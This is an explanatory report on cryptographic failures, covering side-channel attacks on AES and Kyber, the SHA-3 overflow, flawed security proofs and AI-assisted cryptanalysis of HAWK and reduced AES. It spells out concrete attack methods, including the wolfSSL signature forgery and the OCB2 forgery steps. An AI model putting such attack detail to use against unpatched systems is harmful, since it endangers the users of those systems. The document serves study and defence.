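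In 2005 Bernstein used encryption timings to recover a complete AES key from a server running code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. He measured how the average encryption time varied with each message byte on a machine whose key he knew, then looked in the server's timings for the same pattern shifted by the unknown key.

The following year Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer published faster attacks for someone who can run a program on the same computer:

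1. Fill the cache with the attacker's own data.
2. Trigger the encryption of a known message.
3. Read the attacker's data again and time each read. A slow read means that the encryption pushed that data out, which shows which table line it used.

Each line holds 16 entries, so knowing which line was read reveals the upper 4 bits of p ⊕ k and therefore of k. One encryption makes about 36 lookups in each table and reads most of the 16 lines, but it leaves any given line unread about one time in ten. Each unread line rules out a guess for those 4 bits. After enough encryptions the attacker knows half of every key byte, or 64 of the 128 bits, and lookups in the second cipher round give the rest. Against Linux disk encryption, the three researchers needed 800 write operations and 65 milliseconds of measurements.

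NIST's evaluation had overlooked this. Bernstein notes that table lookups were supposed to be "not vulnerable to timing attacks", and NIST had rated Rijndael among the easiest finalists to defend. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper on timing attacks had already listed "RAM cache hits" as a source of leaks, according to *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025). Most large processors now have AES instructions that use no tables in memory, but where these are unavailable, implementers still have to choose between fast tables and slower code that doesn't leak.

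### KyberSlash

Kyber's designers had learned from such attacks and wrote reference code without secret-dependent branches or memory addresses. They left in a division. When a recipient decrypts a Kyber ciphertext, the result is 256 numbers between 0 and 3,328, and the program turns each number t into one bit of the message:

bit = ⌊(2t + 1664) / 3329⌋ mod 2

Many processors divide small numbers faster than large ones. On Arm's Cortex-A72, dividing by 3,329 takes 3 clock cycles if the numerator is below 3,329 and 5 if it is slightly larger, so the division is faster when t is 832 or less. An attacker can send ciphertexts that make t depend on a small part of the private key, time the decryptions and recover the key piece by piece.

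The designers had some reason to think the division was harmless. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which takes constant time on most processors. But compilers generally keep the division when they are set to produce smaller programs, which is a common setting.

A second flaw, KyberSlash2, was in the code that compresses ciphertexts. That code is harmless when a sender uses it, because the ciphertext is public. But a recipient also re-encrypts each decrypted message and compares the result with the ciphertext it received, to detect forgeries. If the received ciphertext is forged, the re-encrypted version has to stay secret, and the division in the compression code leaked information about it.

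Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated both flaws on ordinary hardware:

| Flaw | Processor | Version | Decryptions timed | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 | Cortex-A7 (Raspberry Pi 2) | Kyber512 | 1,835,008 | 10 of 10, in 2 to 4 hours |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-M4 (microcontroller) | Kyber768 | 24,576 | 10 of 10, within 4 minutes |
| KyberSlash2 | Cortex-A55 (in many smartphones) | Kyber768 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

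The four-minute attack used the target's own clock. With a second device doing the timing from outside, it took about 20 minutes.

Goutam Tamvada, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Franziskus Kiefer found the first flaw while writing a formally verified version of Kyber, one with a machine-checked proof about its code. The maintainer fixed the reference code on 1 December 2023, 17 months after NIST had chosen Kyber. Bernstein found the flaw independently and reported it on NIST's mailing list two weeks later, in *variable-time Kyber ref software* (2023). The maintainer asked whether Bernstein had checked that the code ran in variable time on any particular processor, and Bernstein posted examples. On 30 December Prasanna Ravi and Matthias Kannwischer announced the second flaw, and Bernstein posted a program that had recovered a full key in two of three runs, according to the project history kept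 by Bernstein and colleagues.

At least 12 other libraries were patched, including Amazon's AWS-LC and Cloudflare's CIRCL. An advisory from RustSec, which tracks flaws in Rust software, lists one library with no patched version. Fewer users were at risk than the number of libraries suggests, because the attacker needs thousands of decryptions under the same key. The CIRCL advisory, reproduced in Chainguard's *CIRCL's Kyber*, rules out the attack on ordinary encrypted web connections, which use a new key each time. Mullvad, a VPN provider, said its service was safe for a similar reason.

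In *New Vulnerability Announcement on Variable Time Kyber Implementations* (2023), Nadim Kobeissi, who maintained one of the affected libraries, objected that the repaired code contained numbers such as 80,635 with little documentation. Readers can derive that number themselves by dividing 2^28 by 3,329 and rounding down. The code multiplies by it and drops the last 28 bits instead of dividing by 3,329. Reviewers who remember that the unexplained constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor would still prefer a comment explaining the number.

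### The overflow in the Keccak team's code

The flaw in the Keccak team's SHA-3 code lasted longer and was unrelated to timing. Mouha and Celi (2023), in *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, traced it to the final-round update of January 2011. It was still there in August 2022 and had spread to Python and PHP.

Programs often hash a long message in pieces. The vulnerable Keccak code added the length of the next piece to the number of bytes already waiting, to check whether the total fit in the current block. It stored the sum as a 32-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2^32. With 100 bytes waiting and a piece of 2^32 − 50 bytes, the sum came out as 50, so the code treated about 4 gigabytes of data as if they fit in a 136-byte block. Positive Technologies' *PT-2022-5188 · Unknown+11 · Keccak Xkcp Sha-3+11* (2022) gives the smallest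 dangerous piece as 2^32 − 200 bytes.

The program then XORs the message into memory far beyond the block, starting with Keccak's capacity, the part of its state that no attacker is supposed to reach. Mouha and Celi used the flaw to construct preimages, which nobody can do against SHA-3 itself. They also built a file that runs an attacker's code when a vulnerable computer hashes it. MITRE's *CVE-2022-37454* (2022), the official record of the flaw, was published in October 2022.

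The SHA-3 standard needed no change, and OpenSSL's separately written code never had the flaw. Years of attacks on Keccak's permutation could not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the bookkeeping code around the permutation. An ordinary test would also have missed it unless the test included a 4-gigabyte piece of input.

### Power analysis of Kyber

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, so an attacker with a probe can record a trace of each decryption. The main defense is masking. The program splits each secret bit b into random shares,

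b = b₀ ⊕ b₁ ⊕ … ⊕ b_d,

and computes on the shares separately. Any d of them look random, so the attacker has to combine leaks from all d + 1. If the measurements are noisy enough, the number of traces needed grows exponentially with the number of shares.

In 2022 Elena Dubrova and three colleagues attacked masked Kyber software with up to six shares on a Cortex-M4. They trained a neural network on traces from a version with few shares, copied part of it into a larger network for a version with one more share, and repeated this until they reached six. The networks recovered each message bit with a probability above 99 percent. If the probability were exactly 99 percent and errors were independent, an attacker would recover all 256 bits correctly only about 8 percent of the time, and so might have to repeat the measurement. Six shares should still have given much more protection than this.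 The Cortex-M4 is a simple chip whose traces contain little noise, and the same software might resist the attack better on a noisier chip.

Bernstein and colleagues are pessimistic about such defenses, writing that security seems to rest on "the hope that attackers are too far away". That hope may be reasonable for a web server, but it would not be for an inspector's device installed in a rival's data center, where the host could measure the device for months.

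### Bugs that AI systems found in 2026

In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers announced twelve previously unknown flaws. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier quotes the company AISLE as saying that its AI system found all twelve. AISLE also took credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws given official numbers for 2025. In March, OpenAI said its tool had found critical flaws in widely used open-source projects, including the encryption software OpenSSH, GnuTLS and libssh. The Hacker News (2026) lists two numbered flaws in GnuTLS and two in GnuPG, a program for encrypting email and files.

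In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported flaws that Anthropic's model had found in popular libraries, which let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published SHA-3 hashes of their reports as commitments. Anthropic later distinguished these programming errors from the mathematical attacks on algorithms that the same model found, which it announced in July.

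The worst flaw that Anthropic has described in detail was in wolfSSL, a library that by the company's count runs on billions of devices. To check an ECDSA signature (r, s) on a message with hash e, a program computes the point

(e/s)G + (r/s)Q,

where G is a fixed point and Q is the signer's public key, and accepts if the x-coordinate equals r. A certificate names the signature method it uses, and wolfSSL did not check that this matched the signer's key. If a forged certificate named Ed25519, which does its own hashing, wolfSSL skipped the hash and then ran the ECDSA check anyway with e = 0. The first term disappears. A forger can pick any number k, set r to the x-coordinate of kQ and s to r/k, and the check passes. No private key is needed. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* dates the discovery to 26 March and the patch to 8 April.

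Two other wolfSSL flaws were even simpler. One function accepted a signature of two zeros for any message and any signer (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*). Another computed the tag that shows whether someone has altered a message, but overwrote the tag it was supposed to check instead of comparing the two, and reported success (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl*).

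Smaller companies found similar errors. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe seven bugs that their firm's AI auditor found in CIRCL, including a loss of precision in code that splits an RSA key among several parties. Their firm sells the auditor, but Cloudflare fixed all seven bugs.

These results do not show how many flaws remain. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted nine wolfSSL flaws and one OpenSSL flaw credited to Anthropic, but the difference may only reflect where people pointed the model. VulnCheck also noticed that AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. If different AI systems often found the same bugs, that would suggest they can find only a limited number, but one overlap is too little evidence to conclude this.

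Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. Anthropic wrote in May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects of all kinds and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

### What the remedies leave open

Constant-time code avoids using secrets in branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions. Programmers can check for this automatically. Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program uses uninitialized memory. They marked the secrets as uninitialized, so that any division involving a secret triggered a warning. Checking 1,283 implementations took 87 minutes. When they included more key-encapsulation mechanisms, the tool flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, though many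 of those lines may be harmless. A clean result applies only to the compiled program tested and the paths that the test ran.

The processor can also cause constant-time code to leak secrets through its running time. Many chips change their clock speed according to how much power they draw, which depends on the data being processed. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack used this to extract keys from constant-time SIKE software by timing it remotely, weeks before Castryck and Decru broke the scheme itself.

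Formal verification covers every path through the source code and can rule out memory errors like the Keccak overflow. Python has used SHA-3 code from the verified library HACL* since version 3.12. But someone has to state correctly what the proof should establish. The team that discovered KyberSlash1 had labeled re-encrypted ciphertexts as public, so its checker missed KyberSlash2. After the team corrected the label, the checker flagged the division. A compiler can also add a leak to verified source code. For that reason, another group worked in a language close to machine code when it proved the correctness of its version of Kyber, which never contained the divisions.

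Government validation schemes rely heavily on known-answer tests, in which a laboratory checks that the software gives the right output for a given input. These tests catch a wrong table entry but not wolfSSL's missing tag comparison, because the software handled every honest message correctly. Mouha and Celi already knew about the Keccak flaw when they proposed a new test for it, one that varies how a program divides a message into pieces. Validation of software that has to withstand a rival state should therefore consist largely of forgeries the software must reject, and testers would have to keep adding new ones.

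## What security proofs can and cannot replace

A correct security proof covers every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while test forgeries cover only the attacks that testers think of. Designers therefore often offer a proof as a reason to trust a scheme before outsiders have spent years trying to break it. The proof is usually a security reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a mathematical problem that people believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attack exists.

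### The loss in a reduction

Most reductions turn an attack that breaks the scheme with probability e into an algorithm that takes about as long but solves the hard problem with a lower probability, e/L, where L is the loss factor.

Suppose the problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, L is 2^40, and an attack always breaks the scheme after 2^88 operations. The reduction turns this attack into an algorithm that also runs for 2^88 operations but solves the problem only once in 2^40 tries, so finding a solution takes about 2^128 operations. That is no faster than the best known method, so the proof cannot rule out the attack. The proof therefore guarantees only 88 bits of security, although the designers may advertise 128. A state with a million machines that each perform a trillion operations a second could finish 2^88 operations in about ten years. If L were 2^128, the proof would guarantee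 no security.

A designer can make up for the loss by starting from a problem that takes 2^168 operations to solve. With elliptic curves, this requires 336-bit numbers instead of 256-bit ones, which roughly doubles the computing time. Many designers instead choose parameters as though L were 1.

Sometimes the loss matches a real attack. Suppose 2^40 devices, each with its own 128-bit key, all compute an authentication tag for the same message. The usual proof relies on guessing which device the attacker will target, and the guess is right once in 2^40 times. An attacker can collect all the tags (about 18 terabytes), compute the message's tag under one trial key after another, and check each result against the whole list. Each trial has 2^40 chances to match, so the attacker finds some device's key after about 2^88 trials.

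In other cases the loss comes only from the proof. An early proof for one way of signing with RSA lost a factor equal to the number of hashes the attacker computes, which could easily be 2^60. In 2000 Jean-Sébastien Coron proved the same scheme secure with a loss of only about the number of signatures the attacker sees. A large L therefore means that the proof gives little assurance, not that the scheme is weak.

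### Wrong proofs: OCB2 and KINDI

OCB2, a method of authenticated encryption built on a block cipher, appeared in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an ISO standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker could forge messages after seeing the encryption of a single message whose contents the attacker almost entirely knew.

OCB2 encrypts the nonce to get a secret value R, and masks blocks with multiples of R in a finite field where 2R ⊕ 6R = 4R. Write E for the block cipher under the secret key, and n for a block that encodes the length of a full final block. For a two-block message M₁, M₂, the ciphertext is

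C₁ = E(M₁ ⊕ 2R) ⊕ 2R

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(n ⊕ 4R).

For a message with only one block, the ciphertext is M₁ ⊕ E(n ⊕ 2R) and the tag is E(M₁ ⊕ 6R). The forgery works as follows:

1. Get the sender to encrypt a two-block message whose first block is n. Then C₁ = E(n ⊕ 2R) ⊕ 2R, and M₂ ⊕ C₂ = E(n ⊕ 4R).
2. Send the recipient the single block C₁ ⊕ n with the same nonce, and use M₂ ⊕ C₂ as the tag.
3. The recipient removes E(n ⊕ 2R) and gets the message n ⊕ 2R.
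4. The correct tag for that message is E(n ⊕ 2R ⊕ 6R) = E(n ⊕ 4R), which is exactly what the attacker sent.

The proof relied on an earlier theorem about the masked cipher, which holds only if no mask is used both with and without the second XOR. OCB2 uses the mask 2R with the second XOR in a long message and without it in a one-block message. An honest sender never does both under one nonce, but after the sender has used the mask one way, an attacker can make the recipient use it the other way.

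Inoue and Minematsu at first thought that messages stayed private. By mid-November, Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (2018) had extended the attack to recover them. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", though he noted that the designer had recommended the newer OCB3 for years. OCB3 also had a gap, though a smaller one, because its proof relied on an unstated condition on how the scheme handles nonces.

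The forgery needs only a few XORs, yet it took 14 years to find. Inoue and Minematsu wrote that people had studied OCB2 extensively and trusted it because of its proofs. The proofs may well have delayed the discovery, since few cryptanalysts look for an attack that a theorem seems to rule out.

KINDI, a lattice KEM that NIST dropped after the first round, left out a standard safeguard because its designers relied on the proof of a false lemma. Normally, the recipient re-encrypts the decrypted message and checks that the result matches the ciphertext, which takes time. According to the lemma, only one ciphertext could decrypt to a given key, but Fluri and colleagues explain that small changes to a ciphertext can leave the key the same. An attacker can therefore send altered ciphertexts, observe which ones the recipient still accepts, and use the results to work out the private key. Of the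 five AI models the researchers tested, only Anthropic's Mythos 5 found this flaw.

### Correct proofs of broken schemes

A valid reduction gives no assurance of security if the problem it relies on turns out to be easy. SIKE's proof assumed that the isogeny problem with auxiliary points was hard, and the 2022 attack solved that problem, although the proof itself remained valid. A message in the online thread *ideal-svp attacks?* gives the broader example of Shor's quantum algorithm, which breaks a whole group of "provably secure" schemes. Proofs can also improve while their assumptions get worse. Saarinen observed that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over time while the problem they rely on became less clean.

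A proof may also leave out something a real attacker can do. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre proved the security of slightly modified versions of the encryption in SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. Their model treated each encrypted packet as arriving whole, so the proofs did not cover an attacker who sends a packet in pieces. But an SSH packet starts with its own encrypted length, and the recipient must decrypt that length to know how many bytes to wait for. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent an intercepted block to OpenSSH as if it were the start of a new packet, then fed in bytes until the connection failed. The number of bytes they had sent revealed 32 bits of the block's hidden text. The attack worked only about once in 262,000 attempts, and each failed attempt closed the connection.

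Vague specifications cause similar problems. DAGS, a code-based KEM, called for three independent random functions. Its specification built all three from one hash function without saying how to keep them separate. Another NIST candidate, LIMA, did not tell recipients to reject numbers encoded in a nonstandard way. An attacker could therefore change a ciphertext's bytes without changing its meaning and get it past the re-encryption check. All five models that Fluri and colleagues tested found the LIMA attack.

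An attack can also assume more access than an attacker gets in real use. For example, a practical attack on AIM2, the function in the winning version of South Korea's AIMer, takes 23 minutes if the attacker sees the same secret used with about 109 different public starting values. The attack shows that misusing AIM2 in this way is unsafe, but it does not forge ordinary signatures because an AIMer key fixes one starting value.

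MQDSS, a signature scheme eliminated in NIST's second round, failed because its designers chose its parameters without allowing for the large loss factor in their security proof. It was based on an exchange in which a checker asks two random questions and a cheater has to guess only one of them. The designers chose 135 repetitions, which reduced the chance of cheating to about 2^−128. But the signature version takes the questions from hash outputs instead of a live checker (the Fiat-Shamir transform), so a forger can keep retrying in private. Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha noticed that the forger could retry the first set of questions until lucky on some repetitions, then keep those and retry the second set for the rest. The work for the two stages adds instead of multiplying, so a forgery takes about 2^95 operations.

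### The argument over provable security

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes started a long dispute in 2004 with their paper *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They thought the term overstated what a theorem can show when it depends on an unproved assumption. They also doubted that many people checked the proofs. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, in 1994, and it went into industry standards before Victor Shoup found a hole in its proof in 2001. Other researchers repaired the proof for RSA, but with a larger loss.

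The two critics also put real numbers into asymptotic theorems, which describe only what happens as keys grow without limit. For the well-known random number generator Blum-Blum-Shub, at recommended sizes, the theorem guaranteed security only against attackers who ran for far less than one operation. In 2016 they and two colleagues estimated that the theorem connecting the main problem in lattice cryptography to older lattice problems has a loss of around 2^500 for a typical size.

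Their most practical complaint was that proofs encourage designers to remove safeguards. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a key exchange that dropped a check on incoming public keys because its proof seemed to make the check unnecessary. Menezes found an error in the proof, along with attacks that the check would have stopped. KINDI's designers made much the same mistake in 2017.

Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, and several other cryptographers answered Koblitz after he took the argument to mathematicians in 2007. The defenders argued that the critics were blaming rigorous analysis for careless uses of it. Without a precise definition of security, people cannot agree on whether an attack counts. Reductions also let cryptanalysts concentrate on a few problems instead of thousands of separate protocols. Errors in proofs can be useful too, since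 a failed step shows where the scheme needs repair. In OCB2, for instance, keeping the two uses of the mask separate would have stopped the forgery.

Evidence from the NIST competitions supports the case for security proofs. Among the broken schemes that all five models in Fluri and colleagues' test could attack, the most common flaw was a tag that did not properly cover the message length or did not separate different kinds of data, so two different inputs could have the same tag. Such a scheme has no correct security proof, and a serious attempt to write one would probably have exposed the flaw before submission.

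The critics have the better case on the loss factor. Defenders of the lattice theorem usually say that it helps designers choose a sensible kind of problem and that known attacks should determine the key size. That is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for security at real key sizes comes from cryptanalysis. The same message in *ideal-svp attacks?* also warns against taking reassurance from crude summaries. The limits of the theorem and one of the main attacks are far apart, although people liked to present them as meeting exactly because both are about √n.

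The value of a security proof depends on how much attention the scheme has had. Olejnik and Naskrecki found that all eight of the published designs they broke failed one level above their hardness assumption. One, an electronic voting protocol, let a coerced voter's choice be revealed. Rainbow, GeMSS and SIKE had attracted far more experts, and attackers broke them by solving the underlying problem faster. An unchecked proof for an obscure protocol therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as the assumption it starts from.

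### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Assumptions that almost everyone accepts can also turn out to be false. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that the time must grow at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε greater than zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the running time is

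2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O notation omits a constant that depends on the details of the algorithm. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would equal n at 65,536 variables and would fall to half of n only at 2^256 variables. The real algorithm is even less useful. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

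Hundreds of theorems assumed ETH, mostly to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm. Brunner and colleagues found that many still hold in slightly weaker form under a 1990 hypothesis by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. That hypothesis rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), which would be a much larger improvement. They also suggested weaker hypotheses in case this one fails too. Proving theorems from an assumption does little to test it, so ETH's 27 years of use were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

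Ciphers do not normally rely on ETH, but an attacker can translate a cryptographic problem into the kind of problem the new algorithms solve. The Slovak-language news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, reports that Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum did this for elliptic curves in late October. For a curve with b-bit numbers, their algorithm takes expected time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), while the older attack takes about 2^(b/2). Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm would be faster only above 65,536 bits, and most curves in use have 256.

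CIRG mentioned similar attacks on structured lattices and distinguished them from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. These attacks concern learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose results each contain a small random error. In the structured version, the equations follow a repeating pattern. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents an attack that ChatGPT derived with a lot of prompting. The attack first reduces the equations to a smaller modulus that keeps only r bits of each number, then writes them as a network of true-or-false values for the ETH method to solve. The simplest version assumes that every secret number is 0 or 1 and that the errors are spread evenly over a known range. The solver's minimum sizes are so enormous that they prevent any concrete estimate of when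 the attack would become advantageous, according to the paper.

Other recent classical attacks on LWE appear not to depend on the ETH result. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), published in September, gives an attack on LWE without the extra structure that takes time and memory 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) extended this approach to structured problems, including the kind Kyber is based on.

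The next table shows the exponents these formulas give at realistic sizes if each hidden constant is 1. The true constants are unknown, so these exponents are illustrations, not estimates of the computation required.

| Attack | Example size | Work by the new formula | Work to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves, reported by kjfriedo | 256-bit curve | 2^152 | 2^128, best general attack |
| Structured LWE, Smart | 512 secret bits, 5 possible errors | 2^761 | 2^512, trying every secret |
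| Structured LWE, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* | 512 secret numbers, as in the smallest Kyber | 2^280 | 2^143, NIST's target |

These formulas don't require any user to change a key, but they prove that the difficulty of these problems grows more slowly with key size than many people had assumed, and later researchers may find versions with much smaller constants. By contrast, the work needed to break SIKE's assumption fell within weeks from about 2^108 steps to minutes on an ordinary computer. A reduction passes on either kind of change to the scheme, so users have to follow research on the assumption for as long as they use the scheme.

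### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and stated assumptions. It would have rejected KINDI's lemma and the step in OCB2's proof that applied a theorem whose condition did not hold. Using a checker removes almost all the risk of a wrong proof, apart from bugs in the checker.

The risk extends to well-known schemes. In 2023 Manuel Barbosa and colleagues discovered the same gap in several published proofs while formalizing a proof for signatures like Dilithium, which NIST had already chosen. They found a new argument, showed that the claimed security level still held, and checked a full proof for Dilithium in a system called EasyCrypt. The following year Barbosa and a partly different team used EasyCrypt to check a security proof for Kyber.

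Human reviewers are unlikely to catch such gaps reliably. Saarinen describes conference papers whose full versions are 80 pages long, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers do not have to read. He expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a main contribution of a paper, though the tools for cryptographic games are still developing.

Formalizing a claimed attack can also expose errors. In August 2026 Daniel Simon published a claimed fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. If it had worked, it would have threatened lattice schemes. With AI help, Saarinen formalized the algorithm but could not formalize the proof, and two of the lemmas looked wrong. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved that the algorithm does not solve the problem.

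A proof checker does not test the hardness assumption, so a machine-checked proof for SIKE would still have been valid after Castryck and Decru published their attack. It also cannot check whether the definitions match the real world, so a checked proof based on the 2002 model of SSH would not have ruled out the 2009 attack. A checker can make designers write down the exact security loss, but they still have to choose parameters large enough to compensate for it.

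Somebody also has to check that the final statement means what its promoters say. Szeider did this for OpenAI's ETH proof, which the company had checked in the proof language Lean. He found that the formal statement correctly expressed the intended result. Its running time was weaker than in the paper's main theorem, but still good enough to refute ETH. Reading a page of definitions is much easier than checking 50 pages of algebra, and it leaves reviewers more time to attack the assumption.

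## Cryptanalysis by AI models

AI models now attack cryptographic assumptions too. One found the flaw that led to the withdrawal of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, in July 2026. NIST had advanced HAWK to the third round of its second signature competition eleven weeks before the withdrawal.

Léo Ducas and three colleagues published the signature scheme HAWK in 2022. Its signatures are 555 bytes long, less than a quarter the length of Dilithium's shortest. It needs only whole-number arithmetic, whereas the older scheme Falcon also uses floating-point numbers, which are harder to handle safely. HAWK had passed two competition rounds. In its May report, NIST asked for more work on HAWK's hardness assumption but remarked that earlier attacks on related problems "currently appear inapplicable" to the number systems HAWK uses. On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos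 Preview had found in about 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK hides the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, in 2n dimensions. The real versions use n = 512 or 1,024, and a small challenge version uses n = 256. The secret key is an unusual basis for this grid, written as a 2 × 2 matrix B whose entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ with ζⁿ = −1. The public key Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose, gives the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them. Anyone who can work out the grid's perpendicular axes from Q can sign as the owner.

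The standard attack searches for short vectors without using the polynomials. Its running time depends mostly on β, the largest dimension in which the attacker has to find a shortest vector, because one such search takes roughly 2^(0.292β) operations. HAWK's designers estimate that β is 452 for HAWK-512.

The new attack uses a map τ that replaces ζ with −ζ, so that 3 + 5ζ + 2ζ² becomes 3 − 5ζ + 2ζ². Applying τ twice changes nothing. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, define the matrix

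V = B⁻¹τ(B),

which records how τ changes the secret key. An attacker can find V without knowing B:

1. Applying τ to V gives τ(B)⁻¹B, which is the inverse of V. Since B has determinant 1, so does V, and inverting such a 2 × 2 matrix only moves its entries around and changes some signs. This gives a set of linear equations for the entries of V.
2. A second set of linear equations connects V with Q and τ(Q), which are both public. The whole-number solutions to the two sets together form a lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors.
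3. An algorithm that Ducas published in 2023 can be adapted to find all of these vectors with searches in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions. Only V and −V differ from the identity matrix by even numbers throughout, which identifies them.
4. The map that takes x to Vτ(x) is a hidden symmetry of the public key, and it leaves the columns of B⁻¹ unchanged. Searching among the vectors it leaves unchanged, again in at most n/2 + 1 dimensions, gives a key that signs as well as the original.

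Most of these tools already existed. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, showed that any symmetry of this kind would lead to an attack, but they did not know how to find such a symmetry. Straznickas and Weis know of no earlier attack in this family that used a map other than complex conjugation, which would leave a lattice of 3n/2 dimensions.

| Version | Largest search before | Largest search after | Cost before | Cost after |
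|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 211 dimensions | 129 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates |

The first row uses a coarser measure of attack effort than the others. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each in a few hours on one 96-core server, and released the program.

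The attack on HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 is theoretical, though it needs far fewer gates than NIST's targets of 2^143 and 2^272. At 2^108 gates, a state with a million machines that each handle a trillion gates a second would need about 10 million years to recover a HAWK-512 key. But 2^108 is a proven upper bound, and real lattice searches usually need fewer gates. Straznickas and Weis also give a heuristic estimate of about 2^81 gates, which the same machines would finish in 24 days if moving data through memory took no time. Anthropic describes both key sizes as still impractical to attack, a claim that seems much safer for HAWK-1024 than for HAWK-512.

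Doubling n would restore the security level but make the scheme slower and its keys larger. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas said of the design, "We went one step too far," and added that HAWK could still be secure but would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

### How close people were

The Anthropic researcher who ran the search knew theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave advice on organizing the work. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's team in June, which checked it and pointed out which parts came from earlier papers.

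Van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary posted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (2026), which describes an attack that needs searches in 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, or 385 for HAWK-512. The attack grew out of work they had published with others in 2025. They also mention an attack by Hengyi Luo, announced at about the same time, that reaches the same dimension. By the rough formula above, one search against HAWK-512 took 2^132 operations before that week. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack reduces this to 2^112, and Anthropic's to 2^75.

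HAWK would have lost some security that week even without Anthropic, though probably much less. Ducas argues that the last step is often the easiest, and that "the harder part is finding the right direction in the first place." Cong Ling, whose group had also been attacking HAWK, told NIST's mailing list that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. Both have a point, since the model combined ideas that specialists had already published, but those specialists had had access to the 2025 paper for more than a year and had not tried the other map.

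### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result in July was an attack on a version of AES-128 with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. It improves an older meet-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker stores a huge table of fingerprints describing what can happen in the middle rounds. The attacker then guesses parts of the key, works inwards from the messages and ciphertexts, and looks for a match in the table. One stage of the older attack tried 256 possible values and looked up each of them. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it called the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256. This fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other shortcuts made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the time.

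The attack does not apply to full AES and reaches no more rounds than earlier attacks did. It requires 2^105 chosen messages, which a system encrypting a trillion blocks a second would need more than a trillion years to produce.

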